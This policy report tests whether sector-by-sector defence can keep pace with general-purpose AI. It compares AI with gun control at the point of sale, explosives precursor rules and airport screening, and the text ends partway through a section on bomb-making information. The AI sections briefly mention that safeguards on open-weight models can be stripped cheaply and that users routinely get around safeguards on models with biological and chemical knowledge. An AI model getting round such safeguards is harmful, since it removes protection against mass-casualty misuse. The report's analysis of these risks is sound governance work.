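# Defending Society Sector by Sector: Guns, Explosives, Drones and Malware Compared with General-Purpose AI

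## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Sector-specific defence means protecting people from a dangerous technology one field of activity at a time. Gun dealers check buyers' backgrounds, airports screen baggage for explosives, and software makers repair the flaws that malware (hostile software such as viruses) exploits. A sector here is a set of organisations with its own regulator, incident data and experts. In commercial aviation, for example, a national authority licenses pilots, and investigators publish a report after a serious crash.

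General-purpose AI may not fit this arrangement. One model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, can repair a company's software, draft a fraudulent email and explain a laboratory procedure. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) called AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is" and examined how its abuse could threaten digital, physical and political security. The UK government, whose policy relied on existing regulators, conceded a similar point in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in February 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*, the government warned that a single feature or flaw in one model could cause several harms across the whole economy, well beyond the remit of any one regulator. The Centre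 for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, replied that it had long thought a purely sector-specific approach inadequate for such systems.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Guns, explosives, drones and malware each raised mainly one kind of harm.
2. Because each raised mainly one kind of harm, one sector could build the defence.
3. One advance in a general AI model raises several kinds of harm at once.
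4. Adaptation organised sector by sector may therefore fall behind AI.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if simultaneous rises in trouble also strain the sectors. This could happen because the sectors compete for the same specialists, money and political attention, or because no single sector sees enough of the pattern to trace it to its cause. Without such strain, several sectors could each deal with their own share of the trouble at the same time, as separate fire brigades can fight separate fires. People who state the argument often leave this strain assumption out.

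### Counting kinds of harm

A harm domain is a group of harms that reach their victims by the same route. Food poisoning is one example, because salmonella in a restaurant meal and listeria in packaged cheese both reach people through what they eat, even though they come from different businesses. Computer intrusion and infection by a pathogen are also harm domains.

This report defines a domain by the route through which harm reaches the victim. That route depends on neither the tool nor the defender, so a count of domains can contradict the argument. A hobby drone can carry explosives into a crowd or film through a bedroom window, and those are two routes even if a single authority registers the drone. If domains were defined by their defenders, so that aviation security meant whatever the aviation authorities handle, no evidence could count against the first premise. Any technology with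 one responsible sector would raise one kind of harm by definition, however varied the injuries, and a government could make AI a single-domain technology by creating a ministry for it. Defining domains by the tool has the same problem, since "gun harm" and "AI harm" would each count as one.

This still leaves open how finely to divide the categories. In the threefold division of Brundage and colleagues, guns, explosives and drones would all fall under physical security, while a finer division would separate bullets from blast waves. Fraud and political deception are also hard to classify. Both rely on messages that somebody believes, but fraud does its damage through payments and political deception does it through votes, so one could reasonably merge them or keep them separate. The comparison needs to divide the old technologies as finely as it divides AI, because counting coarsely in one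 case and finely in the other can create an artificial contrast.

### Chokepoints, generality and uplift

A chokepoint is a step that most would-be attackers must pass and that a defender can control. The pharmacy counter is a chokepoint for people who want to abuse prescription drugs, but each way to bypass it makes it less effective. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that enriched uranium makes nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable. They see no similar physical bottleneck in AI.

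A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy. Electricity is the standard example, since the same current runs a refrigerator, a hospital ventilator and an electric fence. The internet is another. Thompson notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that even people who think AI is fairly ordinary group it with these technologies, though Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about whether its dangers are also ordinary. Such a technology is difficult for government because many workplaces use it at once. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats AI as infrastructure for this reason, and notes that its spread across sectors makes it harder to oversee AI and assign responsibility.

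Generality differs from dual use. A kitchen knife has good and bad uses, but it is not general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* gives two examples of dual use in AI. A system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower barriers to harmful experiments, and a system that finds software flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers. Each example on its own shows only dual use. The third premise requires a single capability advance, meaning an improvement in what the best available models can do, to bring on both dangers together. Risks that rise together because they share a cause are called correlated risks. For example, a single flood damages every house on the plain, whereas house fires in different streets are nearly independent.

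Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. By analogy, satellite navigation gives a lot of uplift to a visitor with a paper map and almost none to a taxi driver who knows the city. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. A model's high exam score is weaker evidence of uplift, because an exam doesn't compare the model with a search engine or test what people can do with its answers.

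### From the model to the victim

Adaptation means changes in society that reduce harm while the technology and its availability stay the same. Airbags and speed limits are adaptations to the car. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) bases its framework for adaptation on a causal chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Interventions before the first two steps change the AI or who can get it. Each of the other three steps has its own form of adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

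Brundage and colleagues use spear phishing as their running example. In spear phishing, an attacker tailors a deceptive message to one particular person. This normally takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to research the target's contacts and write something plausible. They expected AI to let attackers produce such messages in bulk, even without speaking the target's language. The table follows one attack along the chain.

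| Step | What happens | What could intervene just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes fluent, personal messages | Training that makes the model refuse harmful requests more often |
| Diffusion | A criminal gains access to the model | Gradual release; closing the accounts of customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal automates messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: keeping staff names and contact details hard to find; a credible threat of punishment |
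| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal reaches sensitive files | Defence: staff training, software that flags suspect messages, access for very few people and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | Remedy: false documents planted among the real ones; weaker incentives for knowledgeable staff to work for that state |

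Bernardi and colleagues do not want adaptation to replace the measures in the first two rows, but they think those measures will become less effective over time. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. Small teams with access to a model's parameters can also strip its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions affect legitimate users too, since a model that knows no virology is less useful to medical students as well as bioterrorists. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had made societal resilience a separate pillar of their research agenda because, they argued, the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was insufficient.

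The chain also helps to explain why a general model might be a problem for a society that defends itself by sector. Every misuse of a given model shares the first two steps. The routes to the victims diverge at the third, where one user writes phishing messages and another asks about pathogens, and they have little in common after that. A measure applied before the routes diverge, such as testing a model before release, is a cross-sector defence because it covers many kinds of harm at once. Most adaptation happens after they diverge, within individual sectors. The phishing case complicates the second premise, however, because even a single route to the victim involves several defenders. The employer hides the addresses, a software maker flags the messages and a government deals with the foreign buyer.

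The adaptation lag is the time from the first serious harm, or a credible warning of it, to a defence that works. For smoking, it lasted decades after the dangers were widely understood. The lag can be compared with the adaptation buffer, which the policy researcher Helen Toner describes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. The buffer exists because the first model to reach a given level is expensive, but it runs out as the cost of matching that level quickly falls.

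If the demonstration itself serves as the warning, society goes unprotected for the lag minus the buffer. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. On those figures, a defence that takes three years to build arrives 24 to 33 months late. The gap could be longer, because the same researchers report that users can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, which would make the buffer shorter than it appears. If the third premise is right, a general model exposes several sectors to this gap at once, while a narrow technology exposes only one.

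### Five questions for every case

The same five questions can test the argument on a gun, a virus or a language model.

1. **Which harms rose together?** The answer should count routes to victims, at one grain throughout, and should rest on incidents or measured uplift where either exists.
2. **What input did they share?** Two harms can rise in the same year by coincidence. A common ingredient, device or skill is what makes the risks correlated, and it may also be a chokepoint.
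3. **Who saw the incidents and held the powers?** A body with the data may lack the authority to act, and the reverse. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to be harder for AI than for smoking or climate change, because AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse.
4. **How long was the adaptation lag?** Both ends need dates, and the end date belongs to a defence that worked, which may be years after a law passed. The cause of the delay matters too. For AI-made sexual images of children, Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature and blame slow standardisation and adoption.
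5. **Did the defence also help against other harms?** A hospital's backup generator works in a storm and after a cyberattack. If many defences carry over in this way, a sector that prepares for one danger has partly prepared for the next, and the number of dangers matters less.

### What would count against each premise

The word "mainly" in the first premise allows for some exceptions, but the premise would fail if a second route to victims accounted for a large minority of the serious incidents with guns, explosives, drones or malware. *Power to the People* (Cronin, 2020) presents a subtler challenge. It treats AI, along with robotics, 3-D printing and cyber weapons, as the latest stage of an old trend in which ordinary people gain means of violence that states once monopolised. On this view, AI differs from the older technologies only in degree, and the choice of these four examples exaggerates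 the difference.

Even if one sector did cope with explosives, the second premise may be wrong about why. The sector may have coped because it controlled a good chokepoint, and the narrowness of the harm may have had little to do with it. Evidence against the premise would include a technology that caused one kind of harm but needed several defenders, or one that caused many kinds of harm that a single sector contained.

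The third premise holds only if the same advance provides uplift in at least two domains at about the same time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) largely assumes this, listing meaningful uplift towards weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber capability among the risks that general models carry and narrow systems do not. The evidence is less even. Bengio and colleagues report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, but for biology and chemistry they cite scores above those of PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, which do not measure uplift. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise finds that evidence and severity differ between the main risks, with crime, damage to information and threats to critical systems the most pronounced so far. This unevenness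 does not refute the premise, because biological attacks are so rare that a lack of incidents is weak evidence against uplift. But if uplift in hacking kept rising through several generations of models while uplift in biology stayed near zero, the premise would apply only to computers. It would also be weaker if developers had to train each dangerous skill separately, because the harms would then rise at different times, as they would with separate technologies.

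Some researchers would reject the conclusion even if they accepted all three premises. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, accept that one model serves uses with different risks, from screening job applicants to writing children's stories. They point out that sector-specific frameworks already govern those uses. They want rules to follow each use along its whole chain of risk, because they think rules for the model would be broad and shallow. This argument is persuasive for regulated businesses. Fraudsters answer to no regulator, so for deliberate misuse the argument works only where the chain includes someone a regulator can reach, such as a bank. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about biology, arguing that an attacker with an excellent AI adviser still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical know-how, and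 that screening orders for synthetic biology helps whether or not AI gave the advice.

Toner also favours strengthening defences over restricting models indefinitely, but is more pessimistic about society's chances if several novel threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. This difference depends on the strain assumption. The conclusion would be much weaker if sectors each brought their lag below the buffer while several AI harms were rising, or if evidence showed that they draw on separate specialists and budgets. It would be stronger if an emergency in one sector visibly delayed the defences of another.

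## Firearms: control at the point of sale

American law controls guns mainly when a shop sells one. Congress built this system over about sixty years, starting with rules for unusual weapons and later adding rules for sellers and buyers.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 followed the gang shootings of the Prohibition years. It required registration of machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and silencers, and taxed each transfer at $200, a prohibitive sum at the time. Congress left out ordinary handguns, which accounted for at least 53% of gun murders in 2024, compared with at least 3% for rifles, according to FBI figures in Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S*. The type of gun was often unstated. The Act has recently lost some of its force. Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns from January 2026, and The Shooting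 Wire (2026) reported 185,744 background checks under the Act that August, three times as many as a year earlier. The same month, the Justice Department let a Texas ruling that limits enforcement take effect, according to *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful* (Deese, 2026).

Congress passed the Gun Control Act of 1968 to regulate the gun trade after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The Act required anyone in the business of selling guns to have a federal licence, and people with felony convictions, among others, could not lawfully buy from these dealers. Licensed makers and importers also had to put a serial number on the frame or receiver, the main structural part of a gun. But dealers had little means of checking a buyer's record and usually relied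 on the buyer's signed statement.

The Brady Act of 1993 addressed that weakness. It is named after James Brady, the White House press secretary wounded in the 1981 attempt to kill President Reagan. At first the Act made handgun buyers wait five days. That provision expired in 1998, when the present federal system of background checks replaced it, according to The Journalist's Resource. The buyer fills in a form and shows identification, and the dealer contacts the FBI or a state agency. The agency searches criminal and other records, then tells the dealer to proceed, refuse or wait. If the dealer receives no decision within three business days, federal law generally allows the sale.

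The FBI system processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from a record 39.3 million in 2020, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). Official figures on denials appear much later. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025) counts about 371,000 denials among 22.4 million applications in 2021, or 1.7%. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the FBI also counts repeat checks on people who already hold permits. Denials are also limited evidence of success, because a denied buyer may find a gun elsewhere. Federal law doesn't require unlicensed private sellers to run checks, although some states do.

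Australia went further in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within twelve days the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, register every gun, and make buyers show a genuine reason for owning one and wait 28 days. The government then bought back about 650,000 guns that people already owned, whereas the American laws mostly govern new sales. Gun deaths in Australia were falling before 1996, and researchers still disagree about how much the reform added to the decline.

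### One route, several kinds of death

Guns killed 44,447 people in the United States in 2024. According to the Pew Research Center, 27,593 of these deaths were suicides, 15,364 were homicides and 450 were accidents. Most of the rest involved law enforcement or had an undetermined cause. Gunshots caused all of these deaths, so guns fit the premise that each older technology raised mainly one kind of harm. Robbery is a partial exception, because a robber can harm someone by threatening them with a gun without firing it, and death certificates do not record that harm.

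A single route can still require more than one defence. To prevent a homicide, the defender tries to keep a gun from somebody who may hurt others, and a criminal record is a useful warning. A person in a suicidal crisis may have no such record, so a check at the shop finds nothing, or may have owned the gun for years, so the check comes too late.

Gun homicides and gun suicides also do not always rise and fall together. Between 2019 and 2021, gun homicides rose by 45% and gun suicides by 10%. Over the next three years, homicides fell by 27% while suicides rose by about 5%, to a record high. Idaho has one of the lowest gun homicide rates in the country, at 1.3 per 100,000 people, and one of the highest gun suicide rates, at 13.7. Washington, D.C., has the reverse pattern, with a homicide rate of 18.0 and a suicide rate of 1.5. The two problems can occur together, as in New Mexico, which ranks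 near the top for both, but a fall in one does not reliably indicate a fall in the other.

Political attention has mostly focused on homicide. Suicides already outnumbered homicides in 1968, when Congress was responding to assassinations. Mass shootings prompt many of today's proposals, yet even by the broad definition of four or more people shot, they killed 510 people in 2024.

### What the research finds about particular laws

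The research organisation RAND (2026) has completed a ten-year review of American gun policy, and the final edition draws on 207 studies. RAND grades the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, the highest grade. The table lists some of the grades reported in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026).

| Measure | Deaths it appears to reduce | Strength of evidence |
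|---|---|---|
| Safe-storage laws that keep guns from children | Gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among the young | Supportive |
| Higher minimum age for buying a gun | Gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Waiting periods | Gun suicides; homicides by any method | Moderate |
| Background checks by licensed dealers | Gun homicides | Moderate |
| Gun bans for people under domestic violence restraining orders | Killings of intimate partners | Moderate |
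| Permits to purchase | Homicides, with guns and overall | Limited |

Safe storage has the best evidence, and it addresses both suicide and homicide. A locked cabinet keeps guns from a child who might otherwise cause an accident, harm themselves or attack somebody else. It also takes effect in the home, long after the sale. By contrast, a gun ban tied to a restraining order targets one relationship, and its measured benefit is fewer killings of partners. RAND finds stronger evidence for such bans where the law also makes the person surrender any guns they already own.

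The evidence on waiting periods is unsettled. Medical Xpress (2018) reported on research that found no consistent effect on homicide, but RAND now rates such an effect as moderately supported. Estimates for suicide have also shifted. Compta and Hadah (2025) found a fall of 0.5 gun suicides per 100,000 people, which was not statistically significant. An apparent later version of the study, with Hadah as corresponding author, puts the fall at 0.92, or 12%. Neither version found that people switched to other methods, which matters because a delay that only changed the method would save few lives. If waiting periods do work, the 1998 change to instant checks removed a useful protection. It kept the search for a disqualifying record but ended the federal delay, which was more likely to help a buyer in a short crisis.

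RAND's grades describe how confident it is that a law has an effect, but not how large the effect is. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* examined six classes of law and found that the effects of individual policies after five or more years were generally small and quite uncertain. Of these, child-access laws had the highest probability of reducing deaths. Some laws appear to do harm. For example, RAND finds supportive evidence that homicides rise when states must issue a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. According to Parker's *Guns in Public*, 29 states have gone further since 2013 and dropped the permit requirement.

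### Why the gun is a chokepoint

Defenders can intervene at several points because a gun is a durable object. A factory normally makes it and a business sells it. Its owner then has to carry it to the place of the crime, where a police officer may find it or, as at an airport, a scanner may detect it. The sale is the most convenient of these points because there are far fewer dealers than buyers, and a dealer who breaks the rules can lose a licence.

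The serial number extends this control beyond the sale. When police recover a gun after a crime, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses dealers, can ask the manufacturer where it sent the gun. The ATF then follows the records through any wholesaler to the dealer and the first buyer. That buyer may have sold the gun privately or had it stolen, so a trace often gives police only a lead.

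Control at the point of sale has gaps even without new technology. Americans already own several hundred million guns, and private sales can bypass the federal background check, so the line between a private seller and a dealer matters a good deal. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (May 2026) proposed revising the agency's detailed definitions of who counts as a dealer. ATF maintains that the statutory ban on unlicensed dealing remains fully in force.

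### Guns without a dealer

Home-made guns weaken the arrangement more seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the 1968 Act requires only licensed businesses to mark guns, so people who make one for their own use don't have to. That exemption mattered little while making a gun took skill. Then companies began selling kits that buyers could finish at home, often with no serial number and no background check, and 3D printing gave people another way to make guns themselves. Police reports of untraceable guns used in crimes rose from 1,600 in 2017 to more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, but kit sales were also growing quickly.

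ATF responded in April 2022 by broadening its definition of a firearm to include some partly finished frames and receivers, and kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. Companies that sell these products must obtain licences, add serial numbers and run background checks. Dealers who take in an unmarked home-made gun must mark it within seven days or before passing it on, whichever is sooner. In effect, the rule moved the point of control back from the finished gun to the kit.

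Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that ATF had gone beyond the 1968 Act. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on March 26, 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that a word such as "weapon", which names a thing people make for a purpose, can cover an unfinished object whose purpose is obvious. The Act expressly covers starter guns that someone could readily convert to fire bullets, and Gorsuch found that some kits took similar time and effort to make usable.

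The Court rejected only the challengers' claim that the rule conflicted with the Act in every application. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the makers of particular kits can still argue that the rule doesn't apply to them. The Court also did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that it was unconstitutional because it infringed the right to bear arms and was too vague. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), O'Connor blocked enforcement only against the company Defense Distributed and, for some of the company's products, members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reports that the order extends to future members, so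 the exempt group can grow.

Even if the rule survives, it works only when there is a seller. Someone who prints the main parts from a downloaded file may never deal with a licensed business. Anyone who has a copy of the file can pass it on, as with an open-weight AI model. But the gun still has to be physically made before it can hurt anyone, and police can seize it.

### Divided powers and long delays

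The gun trade has its own regulator, ATF, but it controls only part of the defence. ATF supervises dealers, while state legislatures write most of the rules on storage, waiting periods and carrying. The FBI runs background checks and collects murder data that police departments submit voluntarily. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, compiles gun deaths from death certificates and is best placed to see the suicides, but it has no power over how people buy or store guns. Guns thus count against the premise that one kind of harm lets one sector build the defence.

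The Brady Act passed twelve years after James Brady was shot, and the permanent check system began running five years later. The ATF issued its rule on home-made guns in 2022, five years after the 1,600 reports of 2017, and the courts were still arguing over it in 2026. Politics and constitutional law explain most of the delay. Keeping and checking records required no scientific breakthrough, and Australia's governments agreed on a much broader reform in less than two weeks. The slow response also did less harm than it would have with a fast-moving technology, because what a handgun could do changed little between 1981 and 1998.

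Little of this protection carries over to harms without guns, since a dealer's check does not stop anyone from getting a knife or poison. But guns are used in 76% of American homicides and 57% of suicides, so even a defence limited to guns covers a great deal. The institutions transfer more easily than the individual measures. ATF, for example, also enforces the federal explosives laws, again relying on licences and sellers' records.

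## Explosives: control of ingredients and protection of targets

British explosives law began as protection against accidents. Gunpowder stores sometimes blew up in crowded streets, so Parliament limited how much a dealer could keep. According to Waltham Abbey Royal Gunpowder Mills' *History of Explosives Legislation*, some dealers then divided their warehouses into small compartments to hold more, and an Act of 1725 tried to stop them.

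Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, giving miners and railway builders something much more powerful than gunpowder. The *Explosives Act, 1875*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, covers making, keeping, selling, carrying and importing explosives, and lists dynamite by name. Factories and stores needed licences, inspectors could enter them, and the government could ban any explosive it considered especially dangerous.

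Britain therefore already had a licensing system when Irish republicans known as Fenians began bombing its cities in 1881. Irish-Americans planned and paid for the campaign. The Irish Story's *‘One skilled scientist is worth an army’* describes it as a shift in terrorism from irregular attacks on political elites to a sustained effort to frighten the public. The first bomb, at a barracks in Salford in January 1881, killed a seven-year-old boy. Licences did little to stop people who smuggled dynamite from America or made explosives in secret.

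In April 1883 police found a secret explosives workshop in Birmingham, and within days Parliament passed the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*. The Act made it a crime to cause a dangerous explosion even if nobody was hurt, and to make or keep explosives with intent to endanger life. Anyone who held explosives in suspicious circumstances had to show a lawful purpose, so police could act before a bomb went off. Bombings continued until 1885. Informers, arrests and quarrels among the organisers also helped to end them, so it is hard to say how much the Act achieved.

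The United States licensed explosives during both world wars but had no permanent federal system until 1970. Its early response to dynamite relied more on policing than on licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan write in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the attacks that followed dynamite's invention encouraged the growth of FBI surveillance. The Treasury counted 4,330 bombings, most of them incendiary, and 43 deaths between January 1969 and April 1970, a period of violent protest over the Vietnam War and other causes. In October 1970 Congress required makers, importers and dealers to hold federal licences, keep records and store their stock securely. As with guns, the system relied heavily on sellers, and people who bought explosives within their own state generally needed no federal permit until 2003.

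### Ingredients that farmers and cleaners also use

Licensing finished explosives does not stop people from making their own at home. The chemicals they use, called precursors, also have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning and industry, so banning these chemicals outright would harm many lawful users.

Home-made bombs killed 52 people in London in July 2005. The EU's first common rules on explosives precursors, which took effect in September 2014, limited public access to certain chemicals but let each country choose between a ban and a licence. Terrorists still used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester in 2017 and Lyon in 2019. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), the earlier controls had helped but had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors".

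The 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, works in four stages.

1. Members of the public may not buy or possess listed chemicals above set concentrations. Weaker products stay on sale where they do the same job with less risk.
2. A country may license people to use some of these chemicals at intermediate strengths. Officials must consider the applicant's need, criminal record and storage plans, and whether a safer product would do.
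3. Businesses can still buy the stronger chemicals, but the seller must check who they are and whether the purchase fits their trade. The seller keeps the record for 18 months, because a bomber may wait a long time before using the material.
4. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours. Warning signs include a buyer who cannot explain the intended use or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

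No single sector is responsible for this system. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the health ministry as a responsible authority in Bulgaria, the state mining authority in Czechia and the interior ministry's weapons service in France. Reports of suspicious purchases mostly go to the police. Most of the people who must notice something wrong work in shops and warehouses and have no other role in counter-terrorism.

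Because bombers may switch ingredients quickly, the Commission can add chemicals to the reporting list without a new law. By October 2023 it had not added any under the 2019 regulation, although it had considered several candidates and judged the threat still high, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023). In 2025 the Commission promised to propose revised rules in 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025).

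American policy concentrated on guarding sites that hold large stocks of chemicals. A fertiliser bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995, but Congress authorised security rules for chemical plants only in 2006, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 added to the pressure. The resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), it covered about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. These sites had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fencing, staff checks and computer security, and federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

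The programme lapsed in July 2023 and, more than three years later, has not been restored. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate needed unanimous consent to act before the deadline, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Owners now decide for themselves how much security they need, and they can no longer have employees checked against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can do. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. That is a very low rate, and a person on the list is not necessarily planning an attack, but the vetting cost only about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the original, disagreed, citing the lack of a legal framework.

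Nobody has measured how much the lapse increased the danger. CISA, the department's infrastructure agency, has not assessed the effects and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors could use. GAO also found that CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in one year. The same staff cuts led CISA, which also handles cybersecurity, to reduce both on-site chemical assessments and help with computer incidents. This is some evidence for the strain assumption in the argument about AI, since two sectors depended on one agency's budget. But the cuts came from a political decision, and neither sector was facing a sudden rise in attacks.

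### Passengers and their luggage

Airport screening protects the target wherever attackers get their weapons. Hijackings of American aircraft surged in 1968, and in 1969 hijackers tried to seize about 40 planes. Airlines feared that searching everyone would drive customers away, so at first they checked only passengers who matched a behavioural profile. In November 1972 three hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into a nuclear facility in Tennessee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to screen all passengers and their hand luggage from January 5, 1973.

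Screening for suitcases in the hold took much longer to introduce. In December 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. In 1990 Congress passed a law meant to get better detection equipment into airports within three years. The technology wasn't ready, and the FAA certified the first suitable scanner only in December 1994. Cost and slow installation then limited its use. After September 11, Congress ordered the screening of every checked bag by the end of 2002, but some airports needed another year.

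Measuring this lag from Lockerbie understates it, because there were earlier attacks. In 1955 a man blew up an airliner over Colorado by hiding dynamite in his mother's luggage, and in 1985 a suitcase bomb killed 329 people on an Air India flight. The United States did not screen all checked bags until about 47 years after the Colorado attack.

The table dates each measure from the attack or surge of attacks that prompted it.

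| Trigger | Measure | In effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Fenian bombing, January 1881 | British law against possessing explosives for unlawful purposes | April 1883 | 2 years |
| Surge of American bombings, 1969 | Federal explosives licences | Early 1971 | About 2 years |
| Surge of American hijackings, 1968 | Screening of all passengers | January 1973 | About 5 years |
| Lockerbie, December 1988 | US screening of all checked bags | End of 2002 to 2003 | 14–15 years |
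| Oklahoma City, April 1995 | US chemical facility programme | 2007; lapsed 2023 | 12 years |
| London, July 2005 | First EU precursor rules | September 2014 | 9 years |
| Paris, November 2015 | Stricter EU precursor rules | February 2021 | 5 years |

Governments introduced criminal laws and licences quickly because these required no new equipment. Other measures took longer for several reasons, including scanners that were not yet good enough and the difficulty of controlling chemicals that whole industries need. These dates show when each measure took effect, which is easier to establish than whether it worked.

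### How much credit the controls deserve

The evidence is best for passenger screening. There were 11 hijackings of American aircraft between 1973 and 1976. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that there would have been 41 to 67 more without universal screening and with the chance of arrest held at its 1972 level. An agreement with Cuba in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers probably helped as well. Screening may also have shifted some of the harm to other people. In a 1993 study of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other hostage-taking and assassinations increased.

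Bombings of airliners also became much rarer. The figures below include only bombings that killed more than 100 people.

| Decade | Bombings | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 6 | 1,106 |
| 1990s | 0 | 0 |
| 2000s | 0 | 0 |
| 2010s | 1 | 224 |

Air traffic roughly quadrupled between the late 1980s and 2019, so the risk per passenger fell further than the table shows. But the last of the six bombings in the 1980s was in November 1989, long before American airports screened every bag. Checks that each suitcase belonged to somebody on board, earlier screening in Britain, and political changes may each explain part of the fall. Libyan agents were behind two of the six attacks and a Colombian drug cartel behind another. Libya came under international sanctions in 1992, and the cartel collapsed the following year.

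Later plots give better evidence that baggage screening constrained attackers. Bombers tried to hide explosives in a shoe in 2001, in drinks bottles in 2006, in underwear in 2009 and in air cargo in 2010. None of these attempts destroyed a plane. The one successful bombing in the table, over Egypt in 2015, probably involved an airport worker who could avoid the passenger checks.

The evidence for precursor rules is weaker. Of the 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, 11 were bombings and 15 were stabbings, according to a summary of Europol's figures by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In 2024 arson was the most common method, used in 22 of 58 attacks, and eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025* ranks bombing second. Controls on chemicals may have pushed some attackers towards simpler weapons, but many recent attackers acted alone or in small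 groups and might have chosen a knife anyway.

Terrorism figures also leave out most criminal explosions. The trade publication Counter-IED Report wrote in October 2026 that the Netherlands has more than 1,500 blast attacks a year and that the number has been rising since 2023. Gangs use large illegal fireworks for extortion and revenge. The EU's precursor regulation excludes fireworks, which come under a separate law, so these attackers do not need to buy a controlled chemical.

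Explosives fit the first premise, that an older technology caused mainly one kind of harm, because nearly all their victims are hurt by a blast or its immediate effects. They fit the second premise badly. The aviation sector could protect aircraft, but not the London Underground or an office building in Oklahoma, and controls on ingredients depended on chemical firms, shops, police and several ministries. Some of these protections also worked against other dangers. Airport scanners also find guns and knives, and the American chemical rules covered toxic chemicals that terrorists might release as well as chemicals they might make into bombs.

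### The bill against bomb-making information

Bomb-making instructions are another possible point of control. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law against publishing them. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information on the internet describing bomb-making materials or methods. A chemistry teacher could have broken such a law by posting the same page as a terrorist.

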